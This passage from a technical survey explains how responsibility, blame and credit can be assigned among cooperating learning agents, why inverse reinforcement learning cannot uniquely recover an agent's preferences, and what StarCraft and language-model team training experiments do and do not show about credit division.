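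To get a single answer, the analyst has to make an assumption about the noise. Triantafyllou and colleagues use *Gumbel-max models*. Each possible outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score happens. To find what would have happened under another action, the analyst changes the probabilities and keeps the same random numbers. These models have *counterfactual stability*, which means that the outcome can switch to a different one only if the new action makes that outcome more likely relative to the one that happened. A load that survived a fast trip would therefore also have survived a slow one.

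Another assumption, *noise monotonicity*, is that the outcomes can be ordered so that, for any given action, a higher noise value never leads to a lower outcome. The fragility mechanism satisfies this. With only two outcomes, Gumbel-max models and noise monotonicity both give 1/2, but their answers can differ when there are more.

Either assumption may be false. If the loads are a mixture of brittle and frozen goods, three quarters of those that survive a fast trip would have thawed on a slow one. A simulator that saves its random numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because its code uses one particular way of turning random numbers into events. Its answer is correct if the agents operate only in that simulator, but if the simulator stands in for a real warehouse, the answer rests on an assumption that no one can test from the warehouse's records.

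### Separating skill from luck

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* assumes the second mechanism in the table. When a replay reaches the same state and action as the record, the method reuses the recorded result, and otherwise it draws a new one. According to the paper, this doesn't restrict which decision problems the method can handle, because each has a representation of this kind with the same optimal policy. Having the same optimal policy is enough for training, but responsibility also depends on the choice of representation, which makes the answer 3/10 instead of 1/2.

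The method is for a single agent, and tries to separate the effects of its choices from those of chance. It treats the agent's actions at different steps as the players in a Shapley calculation, and replaces groups of these actions with ones drawn from a baseline policy. In one test, the agent's first action led to one of two branches. On the skill branch, its last action determined whether it earned a reward of 1. On the luck branch, an early coin flip determined the reward, and nothing the agent did afterwards affected it. When the agent won the coin flip, the method correctly gave zero credit to its hundredth and last action.

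What counts as skill depends on the baseline. In another test, an agent picked up a key, unlocked a door and walked to a goal in 13 steps. When the baseline was random behaviour, nearly every step earned similar credit, because any mistake could have prevented success. When the baseline could already walk to the goal but ignored walls, picking up the key and unlocking the door still earned credit, but the steps after the door earned almost none.

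An analyst extending this to a team would have to decide whether a teammate's random choices count as luck. If Karl stumbles and Rosa happens to look round in time to steady the piano, Karl was lucky, but the team's success may be partly due to Rosa's habit of looking round.

### Blame needs more than a cause

Blame depends on what the agent could have known as well as on what its action did. Chockler and Halpern define an action's *degree of blame* as its expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner without knowing which of their rifles holds the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks he has a 1 in 10 chance of having it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

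Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also consider what else the agent could have done, and at what cost. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome, the *degree of blameworthiness* is

δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

where δ is how much more likely the outcome is under a than under a′, or zero if it isn't more likely. The extra cost is zero if a′ costs no more than a. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less an extra cost excuses. The analyst calculates this for every alternative and takes the highest result.

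For the robot that drove fast, δ is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If driving slowly costs 2 more and N is 10, the blameworthiness is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. This result is the same for all three damage mechanisms because it uses only the probabilities before the trip. An investigator can therefore calculate how blameworthy the choice was without knowing whether it caused the damage.

The probabilities used to judge an agent needn't be its own. If a doctor believes a drug is safe because he didn't bother to read the warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read them. A trained policy doesn't come with a statement of its beliefs or costs, so the investigator also has to decide what the agent should have inferred from its observations.

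A team can be much more blameworthy than any of its members. Suppose both agents idle in the both-needed game, each with good reason to think there was only a 5% chance that the other would act. On that estimate, acting would have raised the chance of the reward by only 0.05, so if acting had no extra cost, each agent has a blameworthiness of 0.05. The pair, treated as a single agent, could have secured the reward, so it has a blameworthiness of 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same gap between individual and group blame for fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. They think Chockler and Halpern's measures could help to divide the group's blame among its members, but leave the method to further research.

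An agent can also be blameworthy for something it didn't intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example is Louis, who plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance. Sibella is having lunch with Rufus and dies too. Louis would still have planted the bomb if it could not have harmed Sibella, but not if it could not have harmed Rufus, so he intended only Rufus's death. (If he wanted both dead, he might plant it even if one of them were safe. The full definition therefore looks for the smallest set of outcomes that, once settled, would leave him no reason to act.)

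This test requires the agent's utility function, which gives the value it places on each outcome. The shared team reward can't simply take its place, because an agent may have learned to pursue something else.

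## What joint behaviour can prove about one agent's preferences

An investigator can't judge what an agent intended without knowing what it values. Investigators can try to infer those values from behaviour using *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with a record of a policy in action and looking for a reward function that would explain it. A correct reward function supports a disposition claim because it predicts what the agent would do in situations outside the record.

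### Many rewards fit one agent's behaviour

Even a single agent's behaviour doesn't determine its reward function, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes three reasons why.

- A constant reward explains everything. If all outcomes are worth the same to an agent, any behaviour is as good as any other, including the behaviour in the record.
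- The units are arbitrary. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for reaching four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
- The agent may never have faced the choice that would distinguish two reward functions. A robot that has only ever chosen between a red parcel and no parcel hasn't shown whether it would prefer a blue one.

Amin and Singh regard the arbitrary units as harmless because the choice of units does not change the incentives. Untested choices leave a gap in the evidence that an experimenter may be able to fill.

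Some of these gaps are hard to notice. Suppose a robot picks up a parcel and delivers it one step later, with a discount γ of 0.9 per step. A reward of 10 for delivering would explain this. So would a reward of 9 for picking the parcel up and nothing for delivering it, with a penalty of 1 for each extra step spent holding it and a penalty of 10 for putting it down anywhere else. The two reward functions rank all the robot's plans in the same order. This kind of change, called *reward shaping*, moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing which plan is best, so we can't tell from the robot's behaviour whether it values deliveries or pick-ups.

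Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that fits a given policy. They assume that the agent is *entropy-regularised*, which means that it maximises its return plus a bonus for unpredictable choices. Such an agent takes every action sometimes, and takes better actions more often. The reward functions that produce its policy π are exactly

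r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where λ is the size of the bonus, s′ is the next state and v can be any function of the state. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 80 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 20 are the values of v, which the analyst can choose freely.

Every policy that gives all actions a positive probability has a matching reward function, however the policy came about. Finding a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour in one environment is therefore no evidence that the agent pursues anything.

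### Teammates leave more rewards open

With several agents, the best action for one depends on what the others do, so analysts usually assume that the recorded behaviour is a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint policy in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which rewards are compatible with such an equilibrium. When the policies are deterministic, the restrictions on agent i's reward in a state s depend on which agents depart from the equilibrium.

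1. If everyone takes the equilibrium action, the reward is V(s) − γ E[V(s′)], where V is any function of the state.
2. If only agent i departs, the reward is given by the same expression minus some amount that is zero or more, so that departing doesn't pay.
3. If any other agent departs, the reward can be any number.

(The formula in their Lemma 4.1 has no free term for departures by other agents, but their definition of a compatible reward doesn't restrict those cases, and neither does their main example.)

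That example is a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. In Freihaut and Ramponi's version, each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 if they choose differently. The two always get the same reward, so this is also a team with a shared reward.

Suppose both hunt stag every time. The analyst can conclude that each hunter's reward for this is at least as high as its reward for hunting hare while the other hunts stag. But the record doesn't restrict either hunter's reward when both hunt hare, which could be −10 or a million.

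Freihaut and Ramponi give two compatible reward tables that change the game completely.

| | True rewards | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| One hunts stag, one hunts hare | 0 each | 0 each | −1 for the stag hunter, 2 for the hare hunter |
| Both hunt hare | 1 each | −1 each | −10 each |

In the first alternative, a hunter does better with stag whatever its partner does. In the second, one hunter hunting stag while the other hunts hare is also an equilibrium. Both alternatives fit the record perfectly, but if hunter 2 switches to hare, they wrongly predict that hunter 1 will keep hunting stag. Under the true rewards, hunter 1 would switch to hare too.

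An analyst could require the reward function to explain all the equilibria of the original game, but the record shows only one. Freihaut and Ramponi add that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general.

### What occasional mistakes reveal

If agents always take the best action, an observer can learn only that it is the best. If they sometimes take worse actions, and take an action less often the worse it is, the observer can infer from the frequencies how much better the best action is. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore use entropy-regularised games, in which each agent's choices are slightly random in this way. The resulting joint policy is a *quantal response equilibrium*.

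In their example, hunter 1 hunts stag 78% of the time and hunter 2 does so 89% of the time. They differ because hunter 1 chooses more randomly, to a degree that the analyst knows. Let x be the gain from choosing stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and y the gain from choosing hare over stag when the partner hunts hare. The two hunters' frequencies then give one equation each:

0.89x − 0.11y = 2.58

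0.78x − 0.22y = 2.14

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, which are the true values. This rules out both of the misleading tables.

However, the calculation assumes that the hunters have the same reward table. Each hunter's behaviour gives only one equation about its own rewards, and the two equations can be combined only under this assumption. For a team with a shared reward, the assumption nearly assumes the answer, since the investigator wants to know whether one agent has preferences that its teammates don't. Without it, an agent's behaviour reveals only the average reward for each of its actions, weighted by how often its partner takes each of its own actions, and only up to a constant.

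Freihaut and Ramponi show that stronger assumptions can solve the problem. For instance, in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, they recover the rewards up to a constant if each reward is the sum of one term for each player's action. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also studies zero-sum games with entropy regularisation, and constructs confidence sets for the payoffs. But by treating the game as zero-sum, the analyst again assumes a fixed relation between the players' rewards.

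Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on the equilibrium being unique, which requires enough randomness in the agents' choices. With less randomness, the same rewards can be compatible with opposite behaviour. If both hunters multiplied their expected gains by 5 before choosing, they would nearly always hunt stag in one equilibrium and each hunt hare about 99% of the time in another.

Rare actions are a practical obstacle because Freihaut and Ramponi's method needs mistakes that a well-trained team seldom makes. The number of samples in their guarantee is proportional to 1/p⁴, where p is a lower limit on the probability of any action, so halving p multiplies the number by 16.

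### Serving the team or valuing the work

The both-needed game, in which the team gets 4 only if both agents act, shows how a single teammate can hide an agent's preference. Suppose agent 1's *log-odds* of acting equal its expected gain from acting. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability of acting to its probability of idling.

If agent 1 serves the team reward and its teammate acts 90% of the time, agent 1's expected gain from acting is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. An agent that is indifferent to the team reward but places a private value of 3.6 on acting would behave in exactly the same way, and the difference would appear only when the teammate's habits changed.

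| Teammate acts | Agent that serves the team reward | Agent that privately values acting at 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | Log-odds 3.6, acts 97% of the time | Log-odds 3.6, acts 97% of the time |
| 50% of the time | Log-odds 2, acts 88% of the time | Log-odds 3.6, acts 97% of the time |

In a hundred rounds with the less active teammate, the first agent would idle about twelve times and the second about three times. These figures are calculated from the formula that *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) gives for a player's choices, with its randomness parameter set to 1.

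More generally, let g₁ be what agent 1 gains by acting when its teammate acts, and g₀ what it gains when its teammate idles. If the teammate acts with probability q, agent 1's log-odds of acting are

q g₁ + (1 − q) g₀

One value of q gives one equation with two unknowns, the gains g₁ and g₀, so no amount of data from a single teammate can determine them. Two values of q determine both. The agent that serves the team has g₁ = 4 and g₀ = 0, and the one that values acting has 3.6 for both. A straight line can always be fitted to two points, so the analyst needs a third value of q to test the model of the agent's choices.

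If the analyst doesn't know how random the agent is, they can learn only the ratio of g₁ to g₀ from two values of q, but that ratio is enough to tell these two agents apart.

### Changing the situation narrows the set

Changing the teammate is one case of a more general remedy, observing a single agent in several environments. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can choose how the agent's actions affect the world and who sees the best policy for each choice. They prove that the experimenter can learn the reward as fully as behaviour allows from a small number of well-chosen environments. A constant reward still fits all the behaviour, and the units of reward are still arbitrary.

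Cao and colleagues prove a related result for entropy-regularised agents. Behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount rates in a suitable environment, determines the reward up to a constant. The parcel robot shows why a second discount rate helps. Suppose it could instead do another job with an immediate reward of 7. With γ at 0.9, collecting the parcel is worth 9 whether the robot gets 10 for delivery or 9 for the pick-up itself, so it should choose the parcel in both cases. With γ at 0.5, a robot rewarded for delivery should take the other job, because collecting the parcel is now worth only 5, while a robot rewarded for the pick-up should still choose the parcel.

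The environments must differ in a way that makes the reward identifiable, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test for this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two reward functions that fit one environment differ by a choice of v, as in the formula above, and a second environment imposes its own conditions on that choice. Rolland and colleagues put both sets of conditions into a matrix and prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. An analyst who knows how both environments work can check the rank before collecting any data.

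They also prove that no number of environments is enough if part of the state is unaffected by the agent or the rest of the state. For example, an agent that likes sunshine can't change the weather, so this preference never affects its choices.

If agent 1 cannot influence its teammate, its behaviour does not show whether it wants that teammate to act. In the both-needed game, suppose agent 1's private reward is the team reward minus 10 whenever agent 2 acts. Agent 1 then gets −6 if both act and −10 if agent 2 acts alone. Acting still gains it 4 when agent 2 acts and nothing when agent 2 idles, so at every value of q it behaves exactly like an agent that serves the team. But it would be better off if agent 2 never acted. This preference would show only if agent 1 could influence agent 2, for example by switching it off.

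Bergerault and colleagues apply the idea of chosen environments to two-player, single-step games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The leader tries to learn the follower's reward well enough to choose a good policy. The researchers prove that in some games, no leader can reliably do this by watching responses to one fixed policy, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm instead repeatedly picks the policy whose response should be most informative, given what it has learned so far. After an initial exploration phase, the guaranteed limit on the leader's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many.

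In a simulated contest between rangers and poachers, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative that Bergerault and colleagues tried. Some alternatives learned from a known equilibrium of the game, which a real investigator would rarely have. The guarantee assumes that the follower responds optimally to each new policy, apart from a known amount of randomness, and that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Bergerault and colleagues leave games with more than one step as an open problem.

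### Recovery tests with known rewards

Researchers can check IRL methods on simulated agents whose rewards they set. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced MA-AIRL, which learns a reward function and a policy for each agent at the same time.

1. The learned policies play the game and produce steps of their own.
2. For each agent, a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell these steps from the recorded ones. Its output depends on a learned score for the step and on how likely the current policy was to take the action.
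3. The policies change so as to make their steps harder to distinguish from the recorded ones.
4. As this repeats, the score comes to act as a reward that explains the recorded behaviour. A separate term in it absorbs the effects of shaping.

Yu and colleagues report that the recovered rewards correlated highly with the true ones in games that mixed cooperation and competition. Correlation is a reasonable measure insofar as behaviour can't determine a reward's units or zero point. But recovered rewards that correlate highly with the true ones across typical situations can still have large errors in rare ones, such as when a teammate does something unusual.

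When several rewards fit the data, the analyst needs some other basis for choosing among them. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) describes a test in which agents using recovered rewards played simulated ball games against an agent using the true ones. The quality of the recovered rewards depended on the analyst's prior assumptions. Assumptions about how uncertain the rewards were and how they varied together mattered more than the initial guess at their values.

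*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) shows how much it can help to have data from different groups. In its model, an agent's reward is its own intrinsic reward plus a weight times the average of its teammates' intrinsic rewards. The weight, called the agent's *altruism*, is zero for an agent that ignores its teammates and negative for one that tries to harm them.

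An agent that helps a teammate may be altruistic or may just enjoy the activity that helps. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each agent appears in two groups that differ enough, by a test like Rolland and colleagues', the equilibrium behaviour determines every agent's altruism exactly and its intrinsic rewards up to a constant. A wrong estimate of an agent's altruism might explain its behaviour in one group, but it would predict the wrong behaviour in the other because the teammates there have different rewards.

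The test used random games with three players, 512 states and five actions. The players were drawn from four agents, which gave four possible groups. Every method got 200 recorded runs in total, either all from one group or split evenly among the four. One of the two new methods, called *direct* in the table below, searches for rewards whose equilibrium matches the recorded behaviour. The other, called *policy-first*, estimates the agents' policies and then searches for rewards under which those policies would be close to optimal.

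| Method | Groups observed | Error in altruism (random guessing = 1) | Error in intrinsic rewards (best method = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-first | 4 | 0.024 | 1 |
| Policy-first | 1 | 0.352 | 7.3 |
| Direct | 4 | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| Direct | 1 | 0.059 | 1.8 |
| MA-AIRL | 1 | 3.313 | 24 |

The two policy-first rows make the most informative comparison because they differ only in the variety of groups. Using four groups cut the error in estimated altruism by a factor of about 15 without any extra runs. The direct method did well even with one group, but it was less reliable in four-player games, and it assumes the same kind of slightly random equilibrium that generated the data. MA-AIRL estimated altruism less accurately than guessing, but it had data from only one group, and Villin and Dimitrakakis had adapted it to a question it wasn't designed for.

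In a second test, three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One was rewarded for cooking, one for delivering and one for both, and all were selfish or slightly hostile to their colleagues. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an artificial partner that used the inferred rewards and whose altruism they could set to any level. With rewards inferred from all three pairings, this partner was almost as helpful as one that used the true rewards. When a rival method was used to infer the rewards from only one pairing, raising the partner's intended altruism didn't help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was pursuing the wrong goal.

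These results apply less directly to a team trained on one shared reward. In the model, new teammates bring new intrinsic rewards, which changes what an altruistic agent pursues. A fixed team reward doesn't change in this way when teammates are replaced. The model also assumes that the agents know one another's rewards and that each group has reached its own equilibrium, but an agent whose training has ended may keep behaving as it did with its old teammates.

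### Unable, uninformed or unwilling

So far, the analyst has known how an agent turns its reward into behaviour. If the analyst is also uncertain about this, the same low effort can have quite different explanations.

Suppose each act in the both-needed game now reduces the team reward by 1. Agent 2's teammate acts 90% of the time, so agent 2 would raise the team reward by an average of 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 by acting. At log-odds of 2.6, it would act in 93% of rounds. In the log, it acts in only 27%.

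- **It may be unable to act.** Agent 2 tries to act in 93% of rounds, but its gripper fails on 71% of attempts and the log records these as idling.
- **It may lack information.** Agent 2 can't see its teammate and behaves as though the teammate never acted. It expects acting to lose the team 1, and log-odds of −1 give a rate of 27%.
- **It may prefer to idle.** Agent 2 has a working gripper and knows its teammate's habits, but places a private cost of 3.6 on acting. Its net gain is 2.6 − 3.6 = −1, so it also acts 27% of the time.

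An IRL method that assumes the agent is capable and well-informed will infer the private cost in all three cases. Other experiments can distinguish the cases. Repairing the gripper would raise the rate to 93% only if the gripper was the problem, and showing agent 2 its teammate's actions would raise it to 93% only if agent 2 lacked that information.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour is enough, in general, to determine an agent's preferences. They call the process that turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, even if it is only one that produces the same policy for every reward function. A policy that always idles could therefore come from an agent that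 wants to idle and plans well, one that wants to act and reliably picks the worst option, or one that wants nothing and idles anyway.

Even an analyst who chooses the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour can't infer its preferences without assumptions about its planning that the behaviour can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that degenerate explanations are among the simplest, because they add almost nothing to a description of the policy itself. They also show that for any sensible pair of planner and reward, a pair with the opposite reward and a planner that minimises it is about equally simple. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the reversed pair makes the same predictions in all of them.

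That work was about human preferences. An engineer studying a trained agent can also test the gripper, inspect the agent's inputs and read the training code. These checks can make some explanations much less plausible. But the training code doesn't show that training worked, and a lazy agent may never have learned to act.

### Roles and shared networks

An agent's behaviour can also reflect the role it happened to get. In the parallel repair system described earlier, one repair is enough, so if both agents' repairs cost the same, it makes no difference to the team which agent does it.

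If agent 1 always repairs and agent 2 never does, the record fits the team reward. It also fits the theory that agent 2 dislikes repairs, because Freihaut and Ramponi's conditions require only that agent 2 does at least as well by idling while agent 1 repairs. Small random differences at the start of training may have decided which agent took which role. The engineer can test this by retraining the team with different random seeds. If agent 2 becomes the repairer in about half the runs, its idleness in the original team was probably due to chance. The original agent 2 would still have a tendency to idle, and might keep idling next to a teammate that never repairs.

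Agents that share parameters can also appear to have different preferences only because their situations differ. Suppose two robots run the same network, which receives no index number identifying the robot. One starts near the shelves and spends its time unloading them, while the other starts near the van and loads it. Each would do what the other does if they swapped places and histories, but an analyst who fits a separate reward function to each robot may wrongly conclude that one likes shelves and the other likes vans.

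When two agents are copies of the same policy, the analyst should fit one reward function to both records. This can help identify the reward function, because the two positions may show how the policy responds to different circumstances. But identical copies are interchangeable, so they can't provide the variety of groups that Villin and Dimitrakakis need.

If the network does receive an index number, it may have learned different behaviour for each number. The analyst can check by keeping an agent's history the same and changing only the index. A change in the action probabilities would show that position alone doesn't explain the difference between the agents, but it wouldn't show whether the network had learned a preference or a role.

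### The training reward and what the agent pursues

The training reward is the number the algorithm used to adjust the network. The trained agent may pursue something else, and a claim about what it pursues has to predict its choices in new situations.

Suppose agent 1 learns the both-needed game with a teammate that acts 90% of the time. Training on the team reward alone gives it log-odds of 3.6 for acting, and the engineers then stop training. If its next teammate acts only 50% of the time, agent 1 still acts in 97% of rounds, because its network receives no information about the teammate. The test with two teammates would classify it as an agent that privately values acting at 3.6, although its training included no such value.

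That classification accurately summarises agent 1's choices in this game, but it may describe only a habit. If the engineers gave agent 1 a new way of doing the same job, it might learn to use it if it valued the job, but a habit of choosing one particular action wouldn't help it do so. IRL alone can't distinguish valuing the job from having such a habit, because it assumes that the agent is optimising some reward, as Rolland and colleagues acknowledge.

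The same reward could have produced different behaviour under a different training history. If agent 1 had trained with many teammates and could observe how active each one was, it might have learned to act 88% of the time with the less active teammate. That agent and the actual agent 1 would have the same training reward and behave identically with the original teammate. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to observe agent 1 with a teammate for whom the behaviour it learned with the original teammate no longer maximises the team reward.

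## Training experiments: whether a better team shows that credit was divided correctly

A training method can raise a team's score for many reasons, and a team can learn well even when the credit given to each agent is badly wrong. Yet researchers who propose a new way of dividing credit usually test it by training one team with the method and another without it. If the first team scores higher, they often conclude that its members received more accurate credit. The test is convenient because it doesn't require knowing what each agent actually contributed.

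### Lazy agents and the early StarCraft results

Sunehag and colleagues described lazy agents in the paper that introduced VDN. They trained pairs of agents in small maze games, and one of the methods they compared used a single learner to choose both agents' actions. This method sometimes produced one active agent and one idle one. Their explanation is that once the first agent has learned something useful, the second agent's exploration mostly interferes with it and lowers the team reward, so the second agent learns to stop exploring. They compare this to a football team whose weaker player stops shooting because his shots lead to fewer goals. Pairs trained with VDN generally did better.

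Foerster and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison for COMA. They used battles from the game StarCraft, in which each unit was an agent and all the units on a side received one reward. One comparison method also had a central critic, but it subtracted the team's average expected return, so every agent got the same score for a joint action. COMA instead subtracts a separate counterfactual baseline for each agent. The two methods differ in little besides how they divide credit.

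| Battle (mean win rate, %) | Separate critics | Central critic, same score for all | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines a side | 47 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines a side | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths a side | 18 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots a side | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The counterfactual baseline added between 4 and 10 points. In three of the four battles the central critic added more than that, although it gave every agent the same score.

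Other differences between methods can easily affect results more than how they divide credit. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) compared QMIX, VDN, COMA and independent Q-learning on 14 battles. QMIX had the highest win rate overall, but independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns from the whole team reward, also clearly beat COMA. Samvelyan and colleagues attributed this to how efficiently the methods use data. Q-learning can reuse stored steps many times, whereas COMA learns only from new ones.

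### Strong teams without any division of credit

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change a policy. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, gave each agent the full team reward and a value estimate based only on its own observations. This method, independent PPO (IPPO), matched or outperformed leading methods that use a joint value function, with little tuning. They suggest that IPPO copes well with teammates whose behaviour keeps changing during training.

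Yu, Velu and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, also tested MAPPO, a version whose value estimate uses information about the whole battle. MAPPO doesn't divide the reward either. These are some of their median win rates, rounded to whole percentages.

| Battle | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 89 | 88 | 76 |
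| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 100 | 98 | 84 |
| Mixed force of 10 against 12 | 91 | 87 | 88 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 94 | 70 | 39 |

The PPO results show that a team can reach a very high score even when the training method doesn't work out what each member contributed. We can't conclude from them that dividing credit is useless, because PPO and QMIX also differ in many other ways. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that the reported advantages of several successors to QMIX depended heavily on details of the code, and that a carefully tuned QMIX beat them.

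This is possible because, with enough data, agents can learn which actions help the team without an explicit division of credit. In the earlier team of 101 agents, one agent's action adds 1 to a score that otherwise fluctuates with a standard deviation of 5. Over 10,000 rounds, the average score in the rounds when that agent acted will exceed the average in the rest by 1, give or take about 0.1. A policy-gradient method makes this comparison implicitly by strengthening the actions that tend to come with high team scores. Dividing the credit can greatly reduce the amount of data needed, but the agents may end up with the same policies either way.

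A high team return is therefore weak evidence that the individual credits were right. The credits could even have been absurd, like the earlier scores of −996 for earning the full reward, because those scores left the expected update unchanged. A poor return doesn't show that the credits were wrong either, since correct difference rewards can leave both agents idle in the game where both are needed.

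### Language-model teams trained on a shared outcome

The same question arises for teams of language models trained on whether their final answer was right. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counts 56 methods for assigning credit in the reinforcement learning of language models up to July 2026, but only four are for multiple agents. Many of the training experiments use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same question and scores each against the group's average.

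Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train a team with two roles on maths problems. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, has the Solver attempt the same problem again without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit, before some rescaling, is

(reward for the team's answer) − (reward for the Solver's answer alone)

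Removing the Solver in the same way would leave no answer, so the Solver's score is instead a weighted mix of the team's reward and the solo reward. The team's reward gets more weight if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

With GRPO, all four base models scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, when trained with CCPO than with a shared reward. Results on other tests varied. On the AMC23 problems, accuracy was higher with CCPO for one model (35% against 20%) and lower for another (45% against 57.5%). With a different optimiser, CCPO lowered one model's MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Li and colleagues advise caution about small differences. CCPO also used extra computation to produce and check the solo answers.

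Removing the Thinker from three trained teams lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 4.6, 1.4 and 1.6 points. This supports the modest claim that the Thinker contributed to those teams' accuracy. But there was no such test of teams trained on the shared reward, so the result doesn't show that CCPO made the Thinker more useful. It also doesn't show that the credits used in training were accurate.

A single one of those credits can be very misleading. Suppose the Solver gets a problem right half the time, with or without the Thinker's text. The two answers are separate attempts, so with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Thinker's credit is +1 in a quarter of cases and −1 in another quarter, even though its text never makes a difference. The credits average out to zero, which is good enough for training, but an investigator would learn almost nothing from the credit for one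 run.

### One comparison under Shapley's name

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a larger team. A planner splits a question into subtasks, and workers carry them out by searching the web or running code. One model plays all the roles under different prompts. In the main experiments, a worker's reward is

0.9 × (1 if the team's answer is right, otherwise 0) + 0.9 × (the worker's credit) + 0.1 × (a score for valid tool calls)

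The paper introduces the worker's credit with the Shapley formula, but SHARP computes only one of that formula's comparisons. It masks the worker's output, keeps everyone else's, and subtracts the new result from the original one. The credit is 1 if masking makes a right answer wrong, −1 if it makes a wrong answer right, and 0 if the result stays the same. The planner receives a multiple of the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits set to zero before averaging.

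This is a difference reward with the worker's absence as the default, and it has the usual problem with redundant agents. Suppose two workers look for the same fact, each independently finds it 80% of the time, and the team needs only one of them to succeed. The team is then right 96% of the time. Removing one worker changes the result only when that worker succeeds and the other fails, which happens 16% of the time, so each worker's average credit is 0.16. Each worker's Shapley value is 0.48, the average of 0.16 and the 0.8 that the worker would achieve alone. In the 64% of runs in which both succeed, neither worker receives any credit, and the planner receives none for assigning them.

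A designer may want duplication to earn low credit if the second worker's 16 points of accuracy don't justify running it. But zero credit doesn't prove that a worker can be removed. By SHARP's measure, about 13% of worker calls after training were useful and 4.4% were harmful, so nearly 83% had zero credit. Those calls may include both irrelevant searches and duplicate searches for something essential, and the credit doesn't distinguish them. The paper suggests that much of this tool use could be redundant or neutral, and recommends more aggressive pruning. However, pruning every zero-credit call at once could remove both copies of the same necessary fact.

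A few more comparisons wouldn't always be enough to recover the Shapley values. *CASI* proves that with four or more members, these values can't in general be determined from the results of the full team, each member alone, and the team with any one member missing. In a team of four, for example, changing what one pair achieves would change the Shapley values but none of those results.

The training gains are moderate. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, accuracy was 47.0% with the shared reward alone, 47.6% with credit given only to the planner, 48.0% with credit given only to the workers, and 50.8% with SHARP. The test set had 200 questions, so the standard error of a score near 50% is about 3.5 points. Across four benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.6%, compared with 30.8% for the best baseline, MATPO, which trains planners and workers on a shared reward. The paper's headline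 gain of 14% over other multi-agent systems is relative to the average of four baselines, one of them untrained.

A worker's credit also depends on what the grader accepts. *Who Deserves the Reward?* gives an example of a worker labelled harmful. The team was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781, and the worker reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that no formal parties existed yet. The team therefore answered that there was no formal party, whereas without the report the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which evidently matched the answer key. The worker's negative credit is correct because its report lowered the team's reward, but it would be a mistake to read "harmful" as a judgement of the worker's research, since the report was historically accurate.

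### Asking a language model who deserves the credit

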